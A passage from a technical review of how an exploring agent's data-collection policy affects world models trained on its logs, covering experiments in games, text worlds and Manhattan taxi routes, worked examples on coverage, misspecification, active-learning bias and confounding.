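Exploration data gave sharper predictions in every game. When the model generated two frames at a time instead of all ten at once, the difference in *Smurfs* grew to 7.4 dB, and the controllability scores in *Super Mario Bros* also moved apart, to 0.76 against 0.57. Participants in a 19-person study rated clips from the exploration-trained model as closer to the real game. Image quality and controllability need separate measures because a model can score well on the first and poorly on the second. In *Super Mario Bros*, a model trained from scratch on exploration data scored 34.00 dB, almost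 level with the pretrained model, but its ΔPSNR was only 0.09, which means the player's actions barely affected its predictions.

The gains are probably enlarged because Savov and colleagues also adapted the part of the model that turns tokens back into pixels, and they report an adapted version only for the exploration data. They acknowledge that this adaptation reduced visual flaws. Sharper rendering raises PSNR directly. It can also raise ΔPSNR, because the effect of an action stands out more clearly when the rest of the image contains less error.

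The test data also favour the explorer. The test clips came from another agent, trained on each game's own reward, with some random actions mixed in. In a platform game, moving right usually brings both surprise and points, so the curious explorer and the test agent would have visited many of the same places, while a random policy stays near the start. This might not hold in a game where surprise and success lie in different directions. Savov and colleagues did not test these models on random or human play, and the results from CoinRun suggest that the explorer's advantage would be smaller on random play.

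One study compared its explorer with two agents driven by other forms of curiosity, but only by measuring how badly the existing world model predicted each agent's play. The model's predictions were worst for the study's own explorer, but an explorer stuck in front of a television showing static would also score well on this measure, because static is unpredictable. Training a model on each explorer's data and comparing the results would have shown whether the play that was hard to predict was also useful.

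### Explorers in text worlds

In a text environment, a language model can be the explorer, the retained world model or both. *WorldLLM* (Levy, Colas and colleagues, 2025) used a small neural network as the explorer and a language model as the world model. In the paper's game, releasing water onto a seed grows a plant, a small animal needs one grown plant to grow, and a large animal needs two.

The world model is a language model whose weights never change. A second copy of it writes hypotheses in plain English about how the game works, and the first copy reads them before making each prediction. In each of 400 rounds, the explorer supplies 150 transitions and the second copy proposes five revisions of the hypotheses. The program accepts a revision if it leads the first copy to assign a higher probability to the observed outcomes, and sometimes accepts a slightly worse one. After exploration,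 the designers would keep the unmodified language model and the final hypotheses.

Levy and colleagues compared explorers with different intrinsic rewards, a random explorer, and several scripted ones. The table gives the share of test cases in which the true next state was among the model's three most probable predictions, averaged over eight runs.

| Source of the data | Move to an object | Pick up one object | Grow a plant | Grow a large animal |
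|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (no hypotheses) | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Random explorer | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Prediction error | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| Learning progress | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Learning progress within hand-made categories | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Script matching the test set's mix of events | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.46 |
| Script moving from easy to hard events | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.54 |

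Of the learned explorers, the one rewarded for prediction error was best at finding how to grow things, even though this reward performs badly around noise. Every action in this game has a single outcome, so there is no noise for the explorer to get stuck on. More complex events also have longer descriptions, which are harder for the language model to predict, so the reward led the explorer toward the events that mattered. Levy and colleagues do not expect this to hold in more complex environments. The explorer rewarded for learning progress, which has the better theoretical case, collected mostly plain movements and produced hypotheses about little else.

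The hypotheses also made some predictions worse. Without them, the language model's top three predictions always included the right outcome for picking up one object. With hypotheses from any explorer's data, they no longer always did. The test set is small, with only three cases of growing a large animal, and results varied widely from run to run.

Levy and colleagues then fine-tuned the language model on the prediction-error explorer's data, adjusting its weights instead of giving it hypotheses. The fine-tuned model scored 1.00 on every kind of event. The explorer had evidently gathered enough data to learn the whole game, and the weaker scores in the table came from the step that turned data into written hypotheses. Comparisons between explorers therefore also depend on the learner. Both approaches did poorly when the wording of the game's observations changed. The hypotheses then gave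 no correct predictions about growing anything, and the fine-tuned model's score for growing a plant fell to 0.07.

The language-model explorer in *One Life to Learn* has a single episode in a survival game with random events, such as the movements of zombies. Each of the coded laws in the retained model predicts a small part of the next state, such as the player's health or a zombie's position. The laws combine as a weighted product:

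p(v | s, a) ∝ Πᵢ φᵢ(v | s, a)^θᵢ

φᵢ is the probability that law i gives to the value v, and θᵢ is the weight of that law. Fitting the weights to the recorded episode pushes the weights of wrong laws toward zero.

The tests used short scripted scenarios covering all the game's main mechanics, so the explorer did not determine which situations were tested. For each step, the model had to rank the true next state against six to ten alternatives that break the rules, such as the player crafting a tool without the materials. It put the true state first 18.7% of the time, compared with 10.8% for an earlier way of weighting the laws and 8.5% for random guessing. The model is still a weak predictor, but it identified the better of two plans in all three planning tasks. Random guessing would get all three right one time in eight.

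These results show little about the explorer, because the main alternatives learned from the same exploration data. The stated reason for exploring with a language model is that a random policy dies too soon to experience most of the game. This is plausible, but the experiments don't include a model trained on random play. The exploration was also more guided than the paper's subtitle suggests. The explorer's instructions mention hostile creatures, gathering resources and crafting tools, though not the specific rules, and this advice influenced the data it collected.

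*How To Train Your World Model* varies the amount of exploration in five text environments, including household chores, online shopping and negotiation. It compares two ways of using the explorer's log. The first fine-tunes a language model on the log. The second, retrieval, leaves the language model unmodified and has it search the log before each prediction and read the five most similar transitions. With retrieval, the explorer's recorded actions remain part of the deployed system.

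The main score measures how useful the world model is to an agent. The agent proposes five actions, the world model predicts the result of each, and the agent takes the action whose predicted result it rates highest. The score is the reward the agent earns as a share of what it would earn if the true environment made the predictions. Fine-tuning beat retrieval in 15 of 20 combinations of environment and language model, but in 9 of the 20, at least one of the two methods did worse than a simple baseline, such as an untrained language model or no world model at all. A hybrid, fine-tuned to use retrieved transitions, beat the other methods in 17 combinations and scored 77%.

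The logs for the fine-tuning and retrieval comparison came from an agent trying to complete tasks. In a separate experiment, the agent was told to explore on 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of its steps. In all four environments tested, 0% and 100% gave the worst results. Fine-tuning worked best with 75% exploration and retrieval with 50%, perhaps because unusual transitions clutter the search that retrieval relies on.

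This is the most direct evidence that neither pure exploration nor pure goal-seeking gives the most useful log, but "useful" here means useful to an agent with a task. Such an agent mainly queries the model about actions that might serve its goal, so the score barely reflects the quality of predictions for other actions. More accurate predictions were also not always more useful. In one text-adventure environment, a language model rated the retrieval model's predictions slightly more accurate on average, but the agent earned more reward with the fine-tuned model.

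### A world model that also learned to act

Meta's Code World Model partly resembles the design. In *CWM*, Meta's FAIR CodeGen Team (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter language model on two kinds of recorded interaction. The first was traces of running Python programs, which showed the variables' values after each line. The second was three million trajectories of a language-model agent trying to fix bugs in software projects. The agent's actions were shell commands and code edits, and its observations were the computer's responses. The team kept failed attempts as well as successful ones because it wanted a comprehensive model of how such environments respond.

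The training objective differs from the one in the four-step design. Code World Model learned to predict the agent's turns as well as the environment's. Leaving aside how the two parts are weighted, training lowers the average of

−log P(o′ | h, a) − log P(a | h)

The first term is the world-model objective from before. The second trains the network to imitate the agent that gathered the data. Because the observations were repetitive, the team left out the first term for a random half of them, which gave more relative weight to the agent's choices.

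The Python traces don't raise the same issue, even though the model predicts actions there too. As *Debugging code world models* (2026) explains, an action in such a trace is the statement the program executes. The program's code and current state determine which statement comes next, so predicting it is part of predicting the world. In the bug-fixing trajectories, the next action depends on what an agent decided.

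The team then trained the model further with reinforcement learning to solve programming tasks, so the released product is an agent. The team also published the weights from before that stage, but it had already trained them to predict the data-gathering agent's actions. Code World Model is therefore a useful contrast to the design in this report, because it was trained on an agent's log on a very large scale and the team kept the agent's behaviour on purpose.

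### Probabilities, not pictures

Few of the tests above check whether a model's probabilities match the simulator's. PSNR compares one predicted frame with the actual frame, and the score is averaged over a person's recorded play. Suppose a curious explorer opened the storeroom in the building and a random one never did. The model trained on the curious explorer's log could score much higher on average even if it gave the corridor lamp a 70% chance of lighting when the true chance is 90%.

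ΔPSNR seems closer to what is needed because it substitutes one action for another, but it compares both predictions with the frame that followed the original action. It therefore doesn't measure whether the model correctly predicts the effect of the substituted action, and a wildly wrong prediction can even raise the score. The ranking test in *One Life to Learn* uses impossible alternatives, so a model that rules those out but assigns the wrong probabilities to possible outcomes could still pass. Levy and colleagues measured the probability of the true outcome, but in a game where every action has only one possible outcome.

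A more direct test is possible in principle, since a simulator can return to a saved state. A researcher could take each available action many times from the same state and compare the frequency of each outcome with the model's probabilities. Repeating this for models trained on different explorers' logs would show whether the explorers had affected those probabilities. All the logs would have to cover the tested states well, because gaps in coverage could hide any other effect. The existing comparisons do not separate coverage from other effects. GameNGen's agent travelled farther than the random policy, but it also behaved differently in places both reached, usually shooting when enemies were present.

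## When does curious data collection bias the model?

A model learns the same P(o′ | h, a) from a curious explorer's log as from a random explorer's log if three conditions hold. The observations must include everything that affects what happens next, the network must be able to represent the simulator's true probabilities, and the log must contain ample data on every situation and action.

The training penalty shows why. Averaged over a very large log, it equals

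Σ d(h, a) · [H(h, a) + KL(P ‖ P̂)]

where d is the visitation distribution and H(h, a) is the irreducible uncertainty about the next observation. P is the simulator's true distribution of outcomes after h and a, and P̂ is the model's. The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero where the two distributions agree and positive where they differ. The explorer affects only d. If the network can match P everywhere, training brings every divergence to zero, and the weights in d stop mattering. One explorer might press the corridor switch 1,000 times and another 50,000 times, but the lamp will light on about 90% of presses in both logs, and both models will learn 0.9.

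Hidden factors that influence both the explorer's actions and their outcomes violate the first condition. Separately, even when the observations are complete, the explorer can affect the model if the data has gaps in coverage, if there is too little of it, or if the network has the wrong form.

### Gaps in coverage

Where d(h, a) is zero, the model's predictions don't affect the penalty. Those predictions depend on the network's architecture, its starting weights and any similar situations in the log. If the explorer never opened a storeroom, the model's images of it will probably resemble the other rooms.

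Hansen and Wang trained a model with 350 million parameters on 200 simulated control tasks and looked for signals of such prediction errors that can be computed without the true outcome. The first is how much the predicted code changes when it is decoded into an image and encoded again. The second is how much the predicted frame still shifts during the later denoising steps. The third is how much the predictions differ when generation starts from different random noise. After adjusting for the amount of motion in the scene, they found that each signal had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with the size of the model's error on 9,000 held-out sequences.

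They conclude that such errors are "first and foremost" a problem of data coverage, but their comparison of predictors only partly supports this. They scored each predictor by how often it ranked a failure above a success, so 0.5 is chance. The three signals scored between 0.87 and 0.94. The number of training frames for a task scored 0.60 for detecting when the model had ignored the player's actions and 0.53 for detecting when the scene had gone wrong. Frame counts may simply be a poor measure of coverage, since a long recording can repeat the same few situations. But distance from the nearest training examples, which measures coverage more directly, scored only 0.81 and 0.73 for the same two failures, while the amount of motion in the scene scored 0.80 and 0.93. Some situations are evidently hard to predict because a lot is happening in them, whether or not the explorer went there often.

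### Too little data

The model's estimates are imprecise where the log contains only a little data. After n presses of the corridor switch, the observed rate has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / n), which is about 0.095 for 10 presses and 0.0095 for 1,000. Curiosity tends to keep n small, because an explorer rewarded for disagreement soon stops earning reward at any one switch. The problem is worst for rare outcomes. If a switch fails once in a hundred presses and the explorer leaves after 50, there is a 61% chance that the log contains no failures.

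The rule for when the explorer moves on can also distort the estimates. Suppose each press has a 50% chance of lighting a lamp, and the explorer leaves once the lamp lights or after two presses. Half of all visits record one success in one press, a quarter record one in two, and a quarter record none in two. The average of these observed rates is 62.5%, although the true rate is 50%. Pooling the presses from many such lamps removes the distortion, because an average visit contributes 0.75 successes and 1.5 presses. A network would therefore learn the right rate if it treated the lamps as one kind of object, but would tend to overestimate the rate if it learned each lamp separately.

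A shortage of data is also the main argument for curiosity, since an explorer that can take only a few actions should not waste them on things the model already predicts well. In *Neural Network Exploration Using Optimal Experiment Design*, Cohn (1994) used statistical methods for planning experiments to choose a neural network's next action. He reported that these methods let the learner minimize its error on new cases by exploring its domain efficiently and completely. He also warned that they would not solve every problem and required a lot of computation.

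### A model of the wrong form

A misspecified model cannot represent the true dynamics, so training has to trade errors in one place against errors in another. The visitation distribution determines how much the errors in each place count. More data does not remove this effect.

A small example shows how it works. Suppose the true relationship is y = x² for x between 0 and 1, and the model is a straight line, y = a + bx. Training minimizes the average squared error, and the best line has

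b = Cov(x, y) / Var(x), a = mean(y) − b · mean(x)

If the explorer samples x uniformly, the mean of x is 1/2 and the mean of y is 1/3. The variance of x and the covariance of x and y are both 1/12, so the slope is 1 and the line is y = x − 1/6.

Now suppose the explorer prefers large values, so that the density of its data is 2x. The mean of x is 2/3, the mean of y is 1/2, the variance of x is 1/18 and the covariance is 1/15. The fitted line becomes y = 1.2x − 0.3. It is closer to the truth at x = 1, where it predicts 0.9 instead of 0.83, and further away at x = 0, where it predicts −0.3 instead of −0.17. The true curve is the same in both cases, and each line is the best possible fit to its own unlimited, noise-free data. The table gives their average squared errors.

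| Line fitted to | Tested on uniform data | Tested on data with density 2x |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform data | 0.0056 | 0.0056 |
| Data with density 2x | 0.0100 | 0.0033 |

The second line becomes more accurate where its explorer went and less accurate elsewhere. Similarly, the CoinRun model from Kazemi and colleagues predicted images best on the kind of play it had trained on last.

A quadratic model, y = a + bx + cx², recovers the true function from either dataset. Its error is zero everywhere when a = 0, b = 0 and c = 1, so it doesn't have to give up accuracy in one region to gain it in another.

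Someone who has to use the straight line can still undo the explorer's preference by weighting each data point by the inverse of its density. The weighted average error is then

∫ 2x · (1/2x) · (x² − a − bx)² dx = ∫ (x² − a − bx)² dx

which is the penalty for uniform data, so the fit returns to y = x − 1/6. The price is instability in a finite sample. A point at x = 0.01 gets a weight of 50, and a point at x = 1 gets a weight of 0.5. Only 1% of the data lie below x = 0.1, yet they now carry 10% of the total weight, and a few chance observations there can tilt the whole line.

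Weighting cannot help where there are no data. If the explorer samples uniformly but only between 0.5 and 1, the fitted line is y = 1.5x − 0.54, which predicts −0.54 at x = 0, where the true value is 0. Inverse-density weights would be infinite in the left half, but there are no points there to weight. Reweighting the points in the right half cannot reproduce the fit to uniform data over the full range, which is −0.17 at x = 0. A least-squares line must cross the curve at least twice within the range of its data, and any line that crosses x² twice between 0.5 and 1 is at −0.25 or lower when x = 0.

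The quadratic model recovers the whole curve from data on the right half alone, but only because the true curve is quadratic. A large neural network can fit the right half just as closely and still take almost any shape on the left. A more flexible network therefore reduces the distortion caused by a wrong form, but it can do worse than a simple model of the correct form where the explorer collected no data.

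### Criteria that trust the model

MacKay (1992) identified this weakness early in work on active learning, in which a learner chooses its own training examples. *Information-Based Objective Functions for Active Data Selection* discusses three measures of how informative a possible measurement would be, each suited to a different learning goal. They belong to the same family as the expected information gain that some curious explorers maximize. All three assume that the set of hypotheses contains the truth, and MacKay suggested that this assumption might prove to be their main weakness.

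If measurements are noisy and the learner fitting the straight line is certain that the truth is a line, the most informative places to measure are the two ends, because points far apart determine the slope most precisely. The textbook chapter *Model-based Design for GPs* gives this as the standard result for a linear model. Taking half the measurements at 0 and half at 1 produces the line y = x. Its average squared error over the whole range is 0.033, six times that of the line fitted to uniform data. The learner also has no reason to measure in the middle, the one place where it would discover that the truth is curved.

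An ensemble has the same blind spot. Five straight lines fitted to different noisy samples from a curve will disagree most at the ends, so an explorer that seeks disagreement will keep going there. With enough data, the lines become almost identical and the reward vanishes, although all five are still wrong. Disagreement measures how much the fit would change with other data of the same kind, not how far the fit is from the truth. Prediction error would reveal the curve, but it would also attract the explorer to noise.

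Even so, there is an argument that a learner may ignore how it chose its data. For a log of actions and outcomes, Bayes' rule gives

P(w | log) ∝ P(w) · Π P(o′ | h, a, w) · Π π(a | h)

where w stands for the model's parameters and π for the explorer's policy. The last product does not contain w, so it cancels. What the log implies about the parameters depends on the outcomes and not on the reasons for the actions, a position known as the likelihood principle. According to Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, MacKay noted the bias from selective sampling but dismissed it on these grounds. They reply that the principle is controversial and that the argument would in any case assume a well-specified model. The straight line supports the reply. The formula correctly says which lines are most probable given that some line is true, and here none is.

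Spreading measurements evenly is safer, but it can still bias the model. *Model-based Design for GPs* covers Gaussian processes, flexible models with a "lengthscale" that sets how far apart two inputs can be before their outputs stop resembling each other. A common precaution is to estimate the lengthscale from a small, evenly spread set of measurements before letting the model choose any. According to the chapter, this even spacing biases the estimate towards longer lengthscales.

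### Correcting the bias, and when not to

Farquhar and colleagues calculated the size of the bias for a learner that picks examples from a fixed pool. Suppose a pool holds 90 easy examples on which the model's loss is 0.1 and 10 hard ones on which it is 1. The true average loss is 0.19. If the learner draws half its examples from the hard group, the average loss on its sample is 0.55, so its training objective gives hard examples too much weight. Of the 15 most-cited papers Farquhar and colleagues examined on active learning with image networks, only two mentioned this bias, and neither corrected it.

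Their better correction, which they call the levelled unbiased risk estimator, multiplies the loss on the m-th example drawn by

vₘ = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) · (1/((N − m + 1) · qₘ) − 1)

N is the size of the pool, M the number of examples drawn, and qₘ the probability that the learner picked this example. If the learner picks at random, every weight is 1. An example that the learner was especially likely to pick gets a weight below 1. The other fractions are needed because the learner never draws the same example twice. For a fixed model, the weighted average equals the true average loss in expectation if every remaining example had some chance of being picked. If some could never be picked, the estimate is too low by exactly their contribution. With these weights, a learner that always ignored the 10 hard examples would on average estimate 0.09 instead of 0.19.

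Training with the weights improved predictions in linear regression but not with neural networks. Farquhar and colleagues trained a network of about 80,000 parameters to recognize handwritten digits from actively chosen examples. The weights removed the bias without making the estimate noisier, but the resulting classifier was slightly less accurate than one trained without them. The researchers found similar or slightly worse results with images of clothing, with a different type of Bayesian network and with a balanced set of digits.

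They explain this by a second bias in the opposite direction. A network with many parameters fits its training examples better than new ones, so its training loss is too low as an estimate of its loss on new data. Actively chosen examples are harder than average, which makes the estimate too high. On the digits, the two biases were of similar size and partly cancelled out, so removing only one made the results worse. They also argue that in a very flexible network each example mostly affects predictions for similar inputs, so an excess of hard examples in one region distorts predictions elsewhere less than it would when fitting a straight line.

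World models usually train on far more data, and the balance may differ there. In Hansen and Wang's training data, the 20 largest tasks supply 26% of all frames and the 20 smallest only 0.7%. They trained their model for another 30,000 steps, sampling every task equally instead of every frame. Equal sampling for the dynamics model improved predicted sequences by 0.88 dB at this stage, compared with 0.42 dB for ordinary sampling of the same frames. It would not have helped a network that could match the truth on every task and had trained long enough to do so. The proportions of the log therefore still mattered for a 350-million-parameter model. This result doesn't contradict Farquhar and colleagues, because the score weights every task equally and equal sampling gives the training data the same weighting.

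The exact correction is also harder to apply to an explorer's log than to a pool. A designer who records the explorer's action probabilities can weight by the inverse of π(a | h), but that corrects only the choice of action in places the explorer reached. The probability of reaching them depends on all its earlier choices and on the environment, and is hard to estimate for camera images. Occasional random actions give every action some chance in every place visited. In the building, if the explorer acts at random one time in ten, each of the four actions has a probability of at least 2.5%, but these random actions will almost never get the key to the storeroom.

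A pool of images has a natural average because it represents the cases the classifier will meet, but a simulator has none until someone decides which histories and actions matter. Information-based criteria do not settle that choice. MacKay presents independence from later tests or decisions as a distinctive feature of Shannon-information designs.

### Preparing for the worst case

One way to avoid choosing an average is to minimize the largest error. Skewed data can then be better than uniform data. Suppose a learner refits the straight line after every measurement, and its explorer always measures where the error is greatest. In the long run, the explorer will divide its measurements among 0, ½ and 1 in the ratio 1:2:1, and the line will approach y = x − 1/8. That line is never wrong by more than 0.125, whereas the line from uniform data is wrong by 0.167 at both ends. The explorer's line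 does have a higher average squared error, at 0.0073 against 0.0056.

*Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (Rigter, Jiang and Posner, 2023) applied this idea to environments that come in many versions, such as buildings with different layouts. Its method, WAKER, estimates the world model's error in each version and sends the explorer more often to versions where the error is large. The usual alternative is to pick versions at random.

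They motivate the method with a bound on regret, which is the reward a policy loses because it trained inside an imperfect model:

regret ≤ 4γ/(1 − γ)² · E[TV(P̂, P)]

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the model and the simulator assign to the same event. If the model gives the corridor lamp a 70% chance of lighting and the true chance is 90%, the distance is 0.2. The average is over the situations visited by an explorer that seeks out the largest errors. The discount factor γ, slightly below 1, reduces the value of later rewards. The bound holds because if the policy that looks hardest for errors finds only small ones, no other policy can run into large ones, whatever its task.

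The guarantee is numerically weak. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the multiplier is 39,600, while a policy can earn at most 100 in total, so the bound is useful only if the average distance is below about 0.0025. The derivation also assumes that the model's internal code captures everything relevant in the history and that the explorer maximizes the error. The true error is unknown during exploration, so WAKER uses estimates. Rigter and colleagues report that it outperformed several baselines, with both curious and random explorers, and that the resulting policies performed better in unfamiliar versions of the environment. Those comparisons measure how well policies perform after training on the data, so they test the model's accuracy only indirectly.

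### Taxi routes and Othello

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared models trained on different ways of moving through the same world. They represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets and generated three sets of routes, consisting of shortest paths between pickups and drop-offs, shortest paths after randomly changing street lengths to imitate traffic, and random walks. Each training example gave the start, the destination and a list of turns such as "north, east, east". Networks similar to language models learned to predict the next turn.

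All the networks did well on simple tests. Their preferred next turn was legal nearly 100% of the time, and the shortest-path model found the true shortest route for 97% of new trips. But legal next moves are weak evidence of an accurate world model. Vafa and colleagues describe a variant of Connect Four on a board 1,000 rows high, where a program that ignores the board and picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

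They therefore used stricter tests based on longer sequences. The compression test takes two different routes to the same intersection, with the same destination, and checks that the model allows the same continuations after both. The distinction test takes routes to different places and checks that the model allows the continuations that are possible from only one of them. In a third test, they replaced some of the model's turns with other legal turns, as if the driver had met a closed road, and counted how many trips still followed real streets to the destination. They repeated these tests with two Othello models from earlier work, one trained on championship games and one on synthetic games.

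| Training data | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid with 10% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Shortest paths with traffic | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Championship Othello | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Synthetic Othello | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

In both worlds, data from purposeful behavior gave the less accurate model. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the taxi datasets ranged from 120 million to 4.7 billion tokens and the shortest-path model was much smaller than the other two. But size alone probably doesn't explain the result. The traffic model had 14 times as many training tokens as the shortest-path model and the same 1.5 billion parameters as the random-walk model, yet it scored about the same as the shortest-path model. The amount of Othello data probably differed too, because championship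 records are limited while a program can generate any number of games.

A more serious difference from the explore-and-discard design is that these networks predict the actions themselves. A model trained on shortest paths should give a low probability to a legal turn that leads away from the destination, because no driver in its data took one. Vafa and colleagues count a turn as allowed only if the model gives it a probability above 0.01, so the distinction test partly penalizes the model for imitating its drivers accurately. The retained model would receive the turn as an input and predict only what follows.

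The failures after detours are harder to dismiss, because after an unexpected but legal turn, the shortest-path model usually went on to direct the car along streets that do not exist, so it had lost track of where the car was. Shortest paths can include almost every street but very few histories in which a car doubles back or wanders. The data therefore has to cover histories as well as places, and the same would hold for a model that predicts observations from a history. Random data was not enough either, since the random-walk model still failed the compression test for half of the states, although it scored 100% when tested only one turn ahead.

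*Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) later used the same benchmark and shortest-path routes, but trained the network to predict several upcoming tokens at once. This tests whether a better objective can compensate for purposeful data, but not how different explorers' data would compare under that objective.

### The same model, five explorers

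Hansen and Wang ran a more tightly controlled comparison. They started with one pretrained model and chose ten tasks from its training data and ten new ones. Five policies each gathered 50 runs of every task: one that did nothing, one that acted at random, an expert at the task, a human at a keyboard, and a curious policy. The curious policy used the world model to plan action sequences for which the first of the three warning signals was high. They fine-tuned a copy of the model on each set of runs.

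The table gives results for the ten new tasks. The first score measures how much better the model predicts images than repeating the last frame would. The second compares the model's error with shuffled actions to its error with the real ones, so a value near 1 means that it ignores actions. The third measures how well a planner performed the tasks using the model, where 1 is best.

| Data gathered by | Gain over a frozen image (dB) | Sensitivity to actions | Task score |
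|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 0.66 | 1.55 | 0.163 |
| Random actions | 2.66 | 2.00 | 0.228 |
| Expert | 2.84 | 2.04 | 0.362 |
| Human | 3.89 | 2.42 | 0.362 |
| Curious policy | 3.00 | 2.00 | 0.325 |
| All five together | 4.02 | 2.34 | 0.390 |

Curious data was better than random data for predicting images and for planning, but no better for sensitivity to actions. The model reached a task score of 0.276 without any fine-tuning, and fine-tuning on the random runs lowered that score even though it greatly improved the predicted images. Each task score averages only three attempts per task, so small differences may be noise. The combined set also contained more data than any single set.

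The image scores in the table come from a test set that is half expert play and half human play. When Hansen and Wang repeated the test on expert play alone, the order of the two best-matched sources reversed. The model trained on expert runs now gained 2.64 dB, and the model trained on human runs gained 2.20 dB. They conclude that the policy most similar to the test data gives the best result. Neither test included curious or random play, so the image scores do not measure how accurate the models were in places that only a curious explorer would visit.

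## Can the model mistake the explorer's habits for facts about the world?

The model can mistake the explorer's habits for facts about the world if the explorer acts on information that the model never receives. The explorer's actions are then evidence about that hidden information, and a network trained on the log will use them to predict outcomes. This is confounding, in which a hidden factor influences both the action and the outcome, so their correlation does not measure the action's effect. Confounding remains even with unlimited data and a perfect fit, unlike errors caused by too little data or a network of the wrong form.

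### Seeing a shot and choosing one

Suppose an explorer in a shooting game can see enemies that are not yet in the model's images. An enemy is present 30% of the time. The explorer shoots 90% of the time when there is one and 10% of the time when there isn't. On average, a log of 1,000 such moments contains these counts:

| | Explorer shoots | Explorer holds fire | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy present | 270 | 30 | 300 |
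| No enemy | 70 | 630 | 700 |

The explorer fired 340 shots, 270 of them with an enemy present, so P(enemy | shot) = 270/340 = 0.79. If the enemies soon come into view, a network trained on this log will learn to show one after 79% of shots. But firing does not cause enemies to appear, so when a player who cannot see whether an enemy is present fires at an arbitrary moment, the probability that one is there is still 0.30.

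Causal inference marks this difference with the do-operator. P(outcome | action) is the probability of the outcome among cases in which the action happened. P(outcome | do(action)) is its probability when someone sets the action, whatever circumstances normally lead to it. If u is the hidden factor, then

P(o | a) = Σᵤ P(o | a, u) · P(u | a)

P(o | do(a)) = Σᵤ P(o | a, u) · P(u)

The two formulas differ only in how they weight the hidden factor. Ordinary training on the log produces the first quantity, but using the retained model to compare possible actions requires the second.

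Repeated shots make the error worse. If the enemy stays out of view and the explorer decides afresh at each step whether to shoot, two shots in a row raise the model's probability that an enemy will appear to 0.97, and three raise it above 0.99. When shots are fired at arbitrary moments, the actual probability stays at 0.30. Testing the model on more recordings of the same explorer would not reveal the problem, because an enemy does appear after 79% of that explorer's shots.

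A better learning algorithm cannot recover the right answer from such a log without further assumptions. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) proves this with two tiny environments. In both, a demonstrator sees a coin flip that the log omits and takes action 1 on heads and action 0 on tails. In one environment, the outcome equals the action. In the other, it is 1 on heads and 0 on tails, whatever the action. The two logs are identical. But if someone else chooses action 1 regardless of the coin, the outcome is 1 every time in the first environment and half the time in the second.

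In the six-room building, the model could wrongly learn that the corridor switch turns on the lamp. This could happen if the explorer saw a timer that the model's images did not show, and pressed the switch only when the timer was about to turn on the lamp. The log would look the same whether or not the switch was connected to anything. The explorer's actions therefore reveal causes only if they vary independently of the causes hidden from the model.

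Curiosity can also produce this kind of log. Say the corridor lamp fails one time in ten, and the explorer hears a hum before each failure, but the log contains only images. An explorer rewarded for prediction error has a reason to press the switch when it hears the hum. If it presses 90% of the time with the hum and 30% of the time without it, a quarter of the logged presses fail, and the model learns a failure rate of 25% instead of 10%. The explorer in Plan2Explore could not do this, because it chooses actions from the world model's internal state, which is computed only from past observations and actions.

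### GameNGen's invented enemies

Other explorers do have information that the model lacks. They may have a longer memory, or their designers may show them part of the simulator's state to speed up learning. Valevski and colleagues gave the agent whose play trained GameNGen the current frame, its last 32 actions and the in-game map. GameNGen received the frames and actions but not the map. They warn that if a player shoots repeatedly, GameNGen might produce an enemy, because the agent would usually shoot when enemies were present.

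Their explanation fits the example above, but calling that example confounding is an interpretation. Valevski and colleagues present the invented enemy as one case of a mistaken heuristic in a model with about three seconds of memory, and they don't report how often it happens. In describing the agent, they don't say whether the map marked enemies. When the frames showed the enemy clearly, the model had the same information as the agent, so the shot added nothing new.

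The noise they added to past frames during training may also have contributed, since they describe no such noise for the actions. A small, distant enemy could disappear in a noisy frame while the record of the shot stayed clear, leaving the shot as the best evidence of the enemy. A simpler possibility is that the model had too few examples of shots fired at nothing, because the agent seldom fired them. More recordings of the same agent should reduce that kind of error, but they would not remove one caused by confounding.

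### Hugging the bear

Confounding can arise even from a complete log if the model skips part of it. In *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning*, Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues (2020) study partial models, which predict the result of a sequence of actions without generating all the observations in between. The game-playing system MuZero plans with such a model. Partial models are fast, but the observations they skip can confound their predictions, because the agent that produced the log acted on those observations.

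In the paper's example, an agent enters a forest, meets a teddy bear or a grizzly bear with equal probability, and can hug the bear or run away. The reward is 1 for hugging the teddy, −0.5 for hugging the grizzly, and 0 for running away. The plan "enter, then hug" has an expected reward of 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. But an agent that can see the bear mostly hugs teddies. If it makes the right choice 90% of the time, nine out of ten hugs in its log are with teddies, and a partial model trained on the log predicts a reward of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.85 for the same plan.

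The mistake matters when the agent can also stay at home for a reward of 0.6. Entering the forest is worth at most 0.5, even to someone who looks before hugging, but a planner that relies on the partial model goes in. Rezende and colleagues ran this experiment with a log from an agent that chose correctly 90% of the time. They note that such a log could also come from an agent with another objective, such as exploration or intrinsic reward. The policy trained inside the partial model earned less than 0.6, although the model predicted more. When they repeated the calculation for the forest without the home option, using 500 randomly generated policies, the partial model overestimated the reward by more as the policy that generated its data improved.

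Rezende and colleagues show in an appendix that a well-trained model doesn't have this problem if it predicts one observation at a time from all earlier observations and actions, provided the agent had no other source of information. The building's world model predicts this way. The error could return if a designer shortened the model's history to save computation or trained it to predict the result of a long plan in a single step.

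Their correction uses the fact that programmers have full access to the agent's code. They choose a quantity z through which everything the agent knows must pass before it affects the action. One choice is the action the agent intended before a random exploratory action replaced it, and another is its list of action probabilities. The program logs z at every step. The model learns how likely each z is and what follows each combination of z and action, and then averages:

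P(o | h, do(a)) = Σ_z P(z | h) · P(o | h, z, a)

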